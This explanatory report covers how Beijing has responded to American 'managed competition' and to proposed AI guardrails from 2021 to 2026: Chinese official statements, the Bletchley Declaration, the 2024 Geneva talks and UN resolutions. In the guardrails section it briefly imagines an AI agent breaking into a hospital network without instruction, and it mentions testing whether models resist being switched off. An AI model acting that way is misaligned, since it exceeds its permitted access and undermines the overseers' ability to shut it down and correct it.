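# How Beijing has received managed competition and guardrails for AI

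## What managed competition and guardrails mean, and how Beijing states its position

Managed competition is an American idea that the United States and China will compete for military, economic and technological advantage, but should agree on limits that keep the rivalry from ending in war or some other disaster. American officials call those limits guardrails. In the past few years they have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where both governments want to lead and an accident or a misread signal could hurt both.

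Beijing at first refused to call its relationship with the United States a competition. By late 2026 it was negotiating guardrails. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). American restrictions on advanced AI chips were still in dispute, and the two countries' trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

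### Managed competition

Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan developed the idea of managed competition before they had the power to try it. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Campbell and Sullivan (2019) asked what the United States wanted from a rivalry with China that most of Washington had by then accepted. Both had served under Barack Obama, and both later took senior posts under Joe Biden, Sullivan as national security adviser.

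Campbell and Sullivan argued against two other policies. One was a return to containment, the Cold War strategy of holding a rival back until its system gave way. They thought this wishful because China was richer than the Soviet Union had ever been and far more integrated into the world economy. The other was a "grand bargain" that would concede China a sphere of influence in Asia. They thought this unenforceable because a stronger China would probably break it. They proposed coexistence instead, in which Washington would treat the rivalry as a lasting "condition to be managed" rather than a problem it could solve.

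The essay's goal, however, was coexistence "on terms favorable to U.S. interests and values," which explains much of the Chinese reaction. Under managed competition the United States would still compete, and the essay's economic program included more public money for American AI research and selective curbs on technology trade with China.

Campbell and Sullivan drew on the Cold War for the limits themselves. Washington and Moscow had set up hotlines, written codes of conduct and signed arms control treaties while each prepared to fight the other. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave the two navies specific rules for avoiding misunderstandings. Campbell and Sullivan wanted agreements with China at least as formal and detailed in every military domain. They reported that Chinese leaders had resisted for fear that good crisis communication might embolden the United States to act with impunity.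 The worry has some basis, because an American captain who can count on a phone call to keep a collision from escalating has less reason to keep his distance from the Chinese coast.

In office, the Biden team repeated the argument in much the same words each time. In Bangkok in January 2024, Sullivan told Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, that the two countries were in competition but had to prevent it from veering into conflict, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024), the government's own published summary. He said much the same to reporters in Beijing that August, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). The wording did soften a little. *U.S.-China Relations in 2024*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that after Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023,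 the American side dropped the word "strategic" but kept "competition".

Sullivan admitted that "managing competition" could sound like an abstract slogan. In a speech on 30 January 2024, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he illustrated it with the administration's actions in 2023. Four senior American officials visited China, and the two sides reopened lapsed communication channels. At Woodside, the presidents agreed to restart counternarcotics cooperation, resume military talks and open a dialogue on the risks of AI. That year the administration also updated its limits on technology sales and restricted American investment in China. American officials used the meetings to explain these measures rather than to trade them away.

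Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, calls the Biden version "strategic competition with guardrails" and distinguishes it from Trump's practice in 2026, which Liu describes as rivalry managed through bilateral bargaining. The talks now center on purchases and tariff cuts, with guardrails included alongside them.

### Guardrails for AI

A guardrail can be a channel, a prohibition or a shared procedure, and the three place quite different requirements on the governments that accept them.

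An incident hotline is the least demanding guardrail. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital network without anyone having told it to, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and couldn't tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A warning from Washington within the hour might settle the matter, but only if someone in Beijing answered and believed it, and neither is certain. A hotline between the two presidents existed in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, but neither side used it. The AI channel of 2026 faces the same practical problem. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

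Under a prohibition on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, each government promises that a human will decide whether to fire. The promise is easy to make, since no leader wants to hand that decision over, but it is very hard to check. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos, but not to see what software runs inside a command bunker or how far an officer with four minutes to decide simply follows the recommendation on the screen.

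Shared safety tests would be the most demanding step for the two countries. Laboratories or government institutes in both would run the same trials on their strongest models and then compare methods or results. The trials might check, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or whether it resists being switched off. But a good test of a dangerous ability also measures how capable a model is, so a government that shares its results tells its rival how far ahead or behind it is. A detailed test for hacking skill could also help train a hacking model. The two sides could exchange methods without results, or results for older models only, but each precaution would make the exchange less useful.

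### Win-win cooperation, linkage and export controls

"Win-win cooperation" is Beijing's standard term for the relationship it wants, in which both sides gain and neither defines the other as a rival. In Haenle and Wilder's *Why Won’t China Admit That It’s Competing With the United States?* (2023), Dennis Wilder, a China specialist at Georgetown University, contrasted this with competition, which he said Xi regards as an American notion of a race with one winner and one loser. Paul Haenle, who had asked him the question, observed that China still competes hard. The term usually appears in the phrase "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation", which Chinese officials repeat on almost any occasion, so readers can learn very little from its use in a statement.

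Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing froze talks between the two militaries and also cooperation on climate and narcotics, which had nothing to do with the island. China had also shut the hotline between the two defense ministries in October 2008 and January 2010, each time over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same with an AI hotline. Suspending contact gives Beijing an easy and visible way to protest, but for the Americans it defeats the purpose of a hotline, because the line is most likely to be closed in the kind of crisis it exists to handle.

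Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. The relevant American controls cover the most advanced chips, the tools for making them and supercomputing equipment. Sullivan defended them as narrow measures against Chinese military modernization and denied that they aimed to hold anyone back. China also restricts exports of some AI technology and, above all, rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. It tightened the rare earth controls in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

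Chips matter so much because training an AI model is, physically, an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training shows it fragments of text, measures how badly it predicts the next one, and nudges the parameters to reduce the error, over and over. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six calculations for each parameter and each fragment:

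total calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. With chips a quarter as fast, the same run would take ten weeks, unless the company could find, connect and power four times as many. Limits on chips therefore make training slower and more expensive, though not impossible, and the handicap grows with the size of the model. This gives Chinese negotiators an obvious reason to bring up chip limits whenever Americans bring up safety.

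### How to weigh a Chinese statement

Chinese officials, newspapers and professors comment extensively on managed competition and guardrails, but not all of their comments count equally. The method for sorting them comes from analysts of wartime German and Soviet propaganda. In *Valedictory*, her last article as general editor of the *China Leadership Monitor*, former CIA analyst Alice Miller defends applying it to present-day China. She distinguishes internal publications from public media. Internal publications circulate among officials and air competing views before the leadership decides. Public media announce the decision afterwards, and everyone then repeats it. A public text is therefore good evidence of the settled position but poor evidence of any earlier disagreement.

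Small changes of wording can therefore matter. Miller's example is the slogan "four modernizations", which Chinese media for years listed in the same order, with agriculture first. In February 1981 they all suddenly put industry first, and kept it there. The switch was plainly deliberate, but nobody in authority explained it, and readers could not learn the reason from the texts alone. The same caution applies to any new phrase about competition with the United States.

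Leaders' speeches and readouts carry the most authority. Xi, as party general secretary and president, outranks everyone, followed by the premier and the other members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and then ordinary ministers. Wang Yi sits on the Politburo, so his words carry more weight than a foreign minister's usually would. The safest version of a remark is the one Chinese media publish, because officials have vetted it, whereas a foreign newspaper may get the wording wrong. The published text establishes the line that lower officials must follow, but not whether they will carry it out or what the leader said in the room.

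Readouts in particular are selective on both sides, so it helps to compare them. Liu did this for the May 2026 Beijing summit and found that Taiwan was the "most important issue" in the Chinese version but did not appear in the White House fact sheet. Neither government necessarily lied, but each chose which parts of the meeting to put on the record.

Ministry spokespeople come next, and the form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks one from the ministry's spokesperson. An answer at the daily briefing ranks lowest. On 28 September 2026, a reporter at the briefing asked Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough as a framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to keep talking to Washington and wanted the United Nations to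 remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer is good evidence of what the ministry was ready to defend in public that day, but it does not commit anyone to a date, a test or a hotline.

China's state-owned outlets do not all speak for the state, though they are often treated as if they do. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains how they rank. An editorial in *People's Daily* gives the view of the party's Central Committee. Articles there under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China", look official but carry much less weight. Michael Swaine, a scholar who had classed them as quasi-authoritative, later reclassified them as a prominent kind of unofficial comment. *Global Times*, a mass-market tabloid from the same publisher, has no such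 authority, though foreign reporters often quote it. Its editor, Hu Xijin, was not announcing policy when he tweeted in 2021 that Chinese missiles would very probably hit Australian soil if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait, a threat that RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) uses as its opening example.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) is a plain report of a Commerce Ministry press conference, so the remarks in it have the ministry's authority, whatever one thinks of the newspaper. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted in the China Project guide, reads unofficial commentary as a sign of domestic pressure on the government, but cautions that the government is allowing that pressure to exist.

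Scholars at universities and state-linked institutes rank last, but they will discuss questions that spokespeople avoid, such as which tests China might share or what it would want in return. Miller points out that an outsider often cannot tell whether a signed article reflects the party line, the view of some part of the leadership, or only its author's opinion. Some of these scholars write in the hope that a leader will adopt one of their ideas, much as American academics do in *Foreign Affairs*. Their work can show what a Chinese expert may safely propose in public, but only a statement from someone higher up or an action by the government shows that Beijing has accepted the proposal.

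## Beijing's refusal to call the relationship a competition, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese officials regularly objected to American talk of competition. They said that competition exists, or that China does not fear it, but that the word misdescribes the relationship as a whole. They objected so often that many foreigners took them to be denying that China competes at all, though none of the official texts contains such a denial. Listing fields in which China competes therefore does not settle the officials' claim, which is about what the relationship mostly consists of and what follows from calling it a contest.

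### What Chinese officials said

At first Beijing was willing to use the word "guardrail". On 23 July 2021 a Xinhua reporter asked Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about an American statement that the relationship was competitive at its core and needed guardrails. Zhao replied that relations did need a guardrail but that the United States could not define it unilaterally (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2021*, 2021). The guardrail he described would restrain only the United States, which he said should stop interfering in China's internal affairs, smearing China and harming its interests.

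Zhao also complained that the American approach did not distinguish the "major aspect" of the relationship from the minor one. The terms are familiar from Mao Zedong's essay *On Contradiction*, where he argued that the major aspect of a thing determines its nature. On that reasoning, Washington could not answer the objection by saying it also wanted to cooperate, because it had already put competition at the core of the relationship.

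Three days later Xie Feng, a vice foreign minister, made the complaint in person to Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, in Tianjin. The Biden administration was then describing its China policy as part competitive, part collaborative and part adversarial. Xie called this a "thinly veiled attempt to contain and suppress China", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xie Feng* (2021), a short official summary. He said the adversarial part was the real one, the collaborative part was an expedient, and the competitive part was a "narrative trap". In a second ministry summary of the same talks, also cited here as *Xie Feng* (2021), he asked the United States to "embrace fair competition and peaceful coexistence with China". So he rejected competition as a label for American policy but accepted it, in the same meeting, as something the two countries might properly do. Axios'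 *China blames U.S. for "stalemate" in first high-level meeting since Alaska* (2021) reported that the Chinese side also gave Sherman a list of demands, including an end to sanctions, visa restrictions and the extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer.

Wang Wenbin, another spokesperson, gave a fuller version on 12 November 2021, three days before Biden and Xi met by video. Sullivan had just said in a speech that the United States would compete vigorously with China but that this need not lead to conflict. Wang answered that "competition does exist in international relations" but should be healthy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2021*, 2021). He called competition unfair when a country forces its own rules on others as international rules, unjust when it serves as a pretext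 for interfering in their affairs, and unethical when it becomes an excuse to restrict their development. He said that defining relations between China and the United States by competition was contrary to the facts.

The state-run *China Daily* blurred Wang's position in its report on his reply, *China encourages US not to regard it as competitor* (Mo, 2021). Wang had objected to defining the relationship as competition, but the headline presents this as a plea not to see China as a competitor at all. His admission that competition exists comes only in the sixth paragraph.

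In his State of the Union address, Biden said that he sought competition with China, not conflict. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on 8 February 2023, while still protesting the American downing of a Chinese balloon four days earlier. She said that China "does not shy away or flinch from competition" but opposed "defining the entire China-US relations by competition", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 8, 2023* (2023). The first part of her answer rules out reading China's objection as a rejection of all competition.

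*China Daily*'s wording again differed slightly. *Beijing contests notion China-US relations must strictly be competitive* (Zhao, 2023) quoted Mao as opposing a definition by "competition alone". That position would be easier for Washington to accept, since the Biden administration always said it wanted cooperation too. The official English uses "entire" instead of "alone" and keeps Zhao Lijian's 2021 objection to labelling the whole relationship as competition.

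Qin Gang, then foreign minister, was much angrier a month later. Qin (2023), *秦刚外长记者会全文在这里!(中英文)*, is a bilingual transcript of his press conference on 7 March. He compared the two countries to athletes in an Olympic race, one of whom keeps trying to trip the other, and called this a foul, not fair competition. In the official English, he said Washington's talk of guardrails means that China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". The Chinese version is blunter. In it, guardrails mean that China must not hit back when struck or talk back when cursed, and the runner who trips his rival wants him to end up in the Paralympics. Qin added that if the United States did not brake, no number of guardrails would prevent a crash.

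Xi's statement has the most authority but the least detail. In Beijing on 19 June 2023, he told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, that "major-country competition does not represent the trend of the times", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Blinken in Beijing* (2023). He also said that neither side should deprive the other of its "legitimate right to development". The remark about competition was a claim about the direction of history, of the kind party leaders often make. It did not deny that China competes, since a government can think competition is outdated and still compete hard. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken’s meetings in Beijing* (2023) points out that the Chinese readouts gave each official a different role. Qin was businesslike, Wang Yi scolded and Xi was the statesman. An admission that China competes, like Mao Ning's, would not have suited Xi's role.

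By March 2024 the wording was a little stiffer. Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador, had said that the Woodside summit "confirmed the judgement of both countries that we are competitors", claiming Xi's agreement with the American description. Lin Jian, at his first briefing as a spokesperson, answered that such comments departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2024* (2024). "We oppose defining the bilateral relations with competition," he said. He left out Mao's word "entire" and her assurance that China does not flinch, but his answer otherwise follows hers closely, so this was probably not a change of policy.

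### Containment and the right to develop

The best case for the refusal is that calling the relationship a competition would have conceded part of the argument for American export controls before anyone discussed a particular chip. A government needs less justification to forbid sales of an advanced chip to a competitor than to a trading partner, because competitors normally try to slow each other down. Chinese officials also had little reason to expect a neutral contest, since Campbell and Sullivan had written in 2019 that they wanted coexistence on terms favorable to the United States.

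At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2023, Sullivan defended guardrails and, in the same conversation, said that the administration was planning further steps to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Washington Times (2023). He again gave a military reason. But the same chips can train both targeting systems and software that reads X-rays, so limits aimed at the army also affect hospitals and companies. This gives some substance to the "right to development" that Xi, Mao and Lin all invoked.

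The right is vaguer than they made it sound, because a country can have a right to grow richer without having a right to buy its rival's best machines. Beijing also answered the American chip limits by restricting exports of rare metals (The Diplomat, *Why Beijing Isn’t Interested in Setting Guardrails for China-US Competition*, 2023). Beijing would say it was retaliating for something Washington started, which may be fair, but the restrictions show that Beijing, too, will hold back another country's industry when it thinks the cause is good enough.

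Qin's objection to guardrails is separate, and in some ways stronger. Washington decides where to apply pressure. It can sanction a Chinese company, sell arms to Taiwan or ban a chip, and none of these counts as a crisis that guardrails would cover. China's likely responses, such as military exercises around Taiwan or the suspension of defense talks, are what American officials want guardrails to discourage. An agreement with identical terms for both countries could therefore still restrain mostly China.

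How far Qin's complaint holds depends on the guardrail. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered naval encounters and left Washington and Moscow free to retaliate in any other way. A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would not deprive China of any useful response to a sanction. The complaint does fit a general undertaking to stop competition from "veering into conflict", because the two governments would then argue over which of them had pushed it toward conflict. American officials usually describe guardrails in these general terms.

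Beijing wanted Washington to adopt a Chinese definition of the relationship. Xi had first proposed the formula that ends in "win-win cooperation" to Obama in California in 2013. According to Brookings, successive administrations did not endorse it because Beijing could read their consent as a promise not to comment on human rights, deal with Taiwan or strengthen American alliances. Chinese officials also gathered remarks by Biden and his staff into a list of "five noes", including no new Cold War and no support for Taiwan's independence, and treated the list as a set of commitments. The list appears in Xinhua's account of what Blinken told Xi. Each government wanted the other to accept its description of the relationship but suspected that accepting the other's would mean giving up a policy.

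### Whether crisis channels embolden American forces

Analysts add that Beijing fears emboldening American forces, a military reason that Chinese officials rarely state outright but that Campbell and Sullivan had reported in 2019. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's, so rules and hotlines that make encounters safer help the United States more than China and may lead to more American patrols.

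The best evidence that Chinese experts think this way comes from International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), which draws on interviews with Chinese experts, most of them current or former staff of government or military think tanks. The report describes a concern that very clear commitments on avoiding clashes would make American crews less restrained. "Don't come, and then it will be safe," one analyst said. The experts spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how close any of them were to decision-making. The report also quotes China's defense ministry, on the record in December 2021, naming American military activity as the root cause of safety problems at sea and in the air. That statement supports half of the argument, but the ministry did not add that safety rules would bring more patrols.

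Campbell, by then out of government, explained Beijing's reasoning in full in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025). In his account, Chinese officials see a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" that would let the Americans keep patrolling and then get out of any crisis. He says party leaders also think that uncertainty deters, because a crew that cannot predict the next interception will be more cautious. He describes a Chinese fighter that came within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea in October 2023.

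Campbell has dealt with Chinese officials for years, but he is explaining why they rejected ideas he had promoted, and he cites no Chinese document. Brookings likewise names no one when it reports a "stubborn belief" among Chinese policy specialists that accepting military channels means accepting the American presence. An opinion piece in The Diplomat makes the strongest claim, calling the lack of guardrails a form of "Chinese-style deterrence" and suggesting that it could help China win battles by preserving surprise, but it offers very little evidence.

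Sullivan said at Aspen that Beijing made the point with an analogy to seat belts: belt the driver in, and he drives more dangerously. He thought it a great analogy for his own side, because seat belts have dramatically lowered the costs of driving. He and the Chinese could both be right, since they are counting different things. A rough formula helps:

burden on China = patrols × (cost of each patrol + chance of an accident × cost of an accident)

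Guardrails reduce the chance of an accident and perhaps the damage it would do, which is what Sullivan had in mind. But Beijing objects to every patrol, including those on which nothing happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 patrols a year, and that each one reduces China's security by 1 unit and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that would reduce it by another 200. The expected loss is 120 units a year. If guardrails halve the chance of an accident on each patrol and the number of patrols then rises to 110, the expected loss is 121 units, so China is slightly worse off even though accidents are much rarer.

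If the harm from an accident were 20,000, because it might start a war, patrols would have to nearly double before guardrails left China worse off. Whether guardrails benefit China therefore depends heavily on how seriously its leaders take the risk that a collision leads to war. Campbell suspects that they play down this risk because they have seen no really dangerous military confrontation with the United States since the Korean War.

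None of these analysts shows that safety rules have led to more patrols. The two militaries agreed to regular consultations in 1998 and to rules for encounters in 2014. The Crisis Group attributes the later increase in American activity to the first Trump administration's desire to challenge China, not to any new confidence that encounters were safe. The evidence that uncertainty deters patrols is no stronger, since the B-52 flew over the South China Sea while most of the military channels were shut.

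Defense channels clearly helped China at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing misread a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea. According to the Crisis Group, American officials used defense channels to tell the Chinese that no attack was coming, which helped calm the situation. If China had not answered, the result might have been worse for Beijing than for Washington.

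Beijing's silence in a crisis also has more mundane explanations. According to War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, China has signed several agreements on crisis communication but rarely uses the links when a crisis comes. Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States* says that Chinese officers would not take American calls during the balloon affair because answering would have meant admitting that there was a crisis. It adds that even senior officials are afraid to answer without clearance from above. Campbell, too, thinks that the party sees crisis channels as a threat to its control of the army.

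Washington sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. After he became defense minister in 2023, Beijing refused to let him meet his American counterpart until the sanctions were lifted. Beijing dismissed him that October, and Xi agreed at Woodside in November to resume military talks. The timing suggests that fear of emboldening American forces may not have been the main obstacle to talks, though by then Beijing had other reasons to want a calmer relationship.

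The military argument applies only partly to AI. A hotline for reporting runaway software does not make it any safer to fly a bomber past Hainan, but it could embolden a government to hack a rival on purpose and then use the hotline to claim that an AI agent had done it by accident. Beijing's complaint about containment applies directly to AI, because the American controls are on the chips that AI companies use.

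### Competing without the word

When Haenle and Wilder discussed the refusal soon after Blinken's visit, Haenle, a former China director at the White House, said they could think of a dozen ways in which Beijing was competing intensively. He did not list them, but examples are easy to find. At the November 2021 briefing where he rejected the competition frame, Wang Wenbin boasted that China had provided more COVID-19 vaccines overseas than any other country. The Crisis Group counts vaccines among the areas where the two powers competed when they might have cooperated, and it says China's military was rapidly expanding its capabilities and its presence in disputed waters.

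Wilder attributed the absence of the word "competition" to China's own form of exceptionalism. Xi presents the country as a civilization with 5,000 years of continuous history and, increasingly, as a model for others, and he promises a peaceful world in which everyone gains. It would be awkward for him to say that he is also trying to beat the Americans. Xi may also dislike the image of a race, as Wilder thought, but Qin had used that image three months earlier to accuse the United States of cheating.

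Mao Ning's sentence is the Chinese reply to the charge of hypocrisy. Beijing had already said that it did not shy away from competition, so examples of it competing do not contradict its position. Critics would have to show that competition outweighs everything else in the relationship. As evidence that it does not, Qin cited the dockworkers of Long Beach, California, who had told him that their families lived off trade with China, and Wang could point to the climate declaration that the two governments had issued in Glasgow that same week. The reply is reasonable, and the title of the discussion, which asks why China won't "admit" that it is competing, is a little unfair to Mao.

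The freeze on climate and narcotics talks after the Taiwan visit of August 2022 is harder to reconcile with Beijing's position. If cooperation were the major aspect of the relationship, one would expect it to survive even a serious quarrel. But Qin called Taiwan the bedrock of the relationship's political foundation, so in Beijing's view the Americans had damaged the basis for cooperating on anything. That makes the position consistent, but it also makes the cooperation Beijing puts first depend on the subject the two governments disagree about most.

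Haenle also wondered whether Beijing was refusing to reopen military channels partly because it disliked the competition frame. At Woodside, Xi agreed to both military talks and an AI dialogue without accepting that frame. Lin Jian was still rejecting the word "competition" the following March, and Beijing did not accept even a limited competition until May 2026.

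## The first talks and declarations on AI, 2023 to 2024

Between October 2023 and November 2024, while Chinese officials were rejecting the competition frame, China published its own principles for governing AI, signed a declaration on the technology's catastrophic risks and opened government talks on AI with Washington. It also co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps committed China to anything that a foreign government could check.

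### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Xi's personal announcement gives it about as much authority as a Chinese text on AI can have. But it is a list of suggestions, and few governments would dispute most of them, such as protecting privacy and helping developing countries.

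Two sentences in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, plainly concern the United States, though they name no country. In the official English version, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. The United States had by then limited chip sales to China for a year, and the Commerce Department tightened those limits on 17 October, the day before Xi announced the initiative, according to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. The exclusive groups presumably included the G7, whose members announced their own AI code of conduct later that month.

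The initiative also has safety clauses, which call for a system of testing based on levels of risk and ask developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Here Beijing uses human control in its broad sense, as a duty for laboratories and companies that is not specific to weapons. On military AI, the initiative asks only that countries, "especially major countries", be prudent and responsible.

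The United States would have to concede more than China to satisfy these clauses. China could meet the safety clauses with its own domestic rules, defined as it chose, while the United States could meet the clause on coercive measures only by dropping its chip controls. Another clause, against using AI to intervene in other countries' "social systems", protects the Communist Party's rule at home.

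### Bletchley and Woodside

Two weeks later, China signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that people will fail to keep a system in line with their intentions. Beijing had therefore endorsed a warning about the danger that AI guardrails are supposed to address, two weeks before it agreed to discuss that danger with Washington.

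The signatories promised to study shared risks and to build their own policies for them, and the text explicitly allowed those policies to differ between countries. They did not promise to test any particular model or to warn each other of accidents.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, where he shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. His delegation used the summit to promote Xi's initiative and to ask for a larger role for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall he took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to the chip controls.

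On the second day, Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the ministerial meeting. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, but his ministry announced the next day that he had attended, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. This shows why Beijing complains about exclusive groups, and that it would rather attend them than stay away.

Drexel thought that Beijing might be joining the safety discussion to gain time for its own AI companies, but he allowed that its concern about safety could be genuine. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI, and Drexel suspected that officials had approved it. Signing required so little of China that its signature is consistent with either explanation.

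Xi and Biden agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November. Their readouts already differed on the purpose of the talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes them as a way to address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "government talks on AI" among areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk. That left China free to bring up chips. Xi had just told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

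The two versions also handle competition differently. Only the American one has Biden emphasizing that the two countries "are in competition". In the Chinese one, Xi replies in effect that competition between major countries cannot solve their problems or the world's. Yet both include a joint commitment to "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship". Beijing could accept this wording because its spokespeople had said since 2021 that competition was only part of the relationship. The wording did not support Ambassador Burns's later claim that both countries had judged themselves competitors, but in accepting it Beijing conceded rather more than Lin Jian's flat answer to Burns suggested.

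### The Geneva talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the party's central foreign affairs office.

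Each government published a short account. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the delegations compared their approaches to AI safety, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The statement ends by calling open communication on AI risk an important part of "responsibly managing competition". It attributes that view only to the United States, so even by the American account, China had not endorsed it.

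Yang's department published the Chinese account on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, republished it with a translation. In it, the Chinese side asked that the United Nations be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on China over AI. The version on the Chinese government's English website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "restrictions and repression", which is a little closer to the harsh wording of the Chinese. A departmental blog is not a high-ranking official source, but the complaint was undoubtedly policy, because Xi had made it to Biden six months earlier.

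Neither government reported the other's complaint. The Chinese account lists two points in common: that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that the two sides would carry out what their presidents had agreed. It gives no date for another meeting.

No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that the first round had made no meaningful progress. One likely reason is that the delegations had come for different purposes. Geopolitechs inferred from the seniority of the American technology officials that Washington saw the talks as a professional exchange on AI safety. Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States, in which the chip controls were a major grievance. But his delegation also included the agencies that regulate AI in China, which could have discussed safety in detail.

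RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted the Chinese protest and warned that no one could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the US-China relationship. Drexel said that American diplomats often complained that China put its larger quarrel with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate and space debris.

After Wang Yi met Sullivan in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, the Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round of the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The dialogue seems to have lapsed because the American election was by then ten weeks away and the first round had left the officials with no joint work to continue, not because either side canceled it.

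### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. Ten days earlier, 55 countries had sponsored the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). China was not among them, but it had joined by the time of the vote. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported 123 co-sponsors besides the United States.

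On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Bloomberg (2024) reported that it had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. Each government had now co-sponsored the other's resolution. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, and both exclude military uses of AI.

To get American support, China had to accept milder language than Xi's. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, but contains nothing about exclusive groups or unilateral coercive measures. It encourages the transfer of technology to poorer countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so a government that does not want to sell its chips can refuse.

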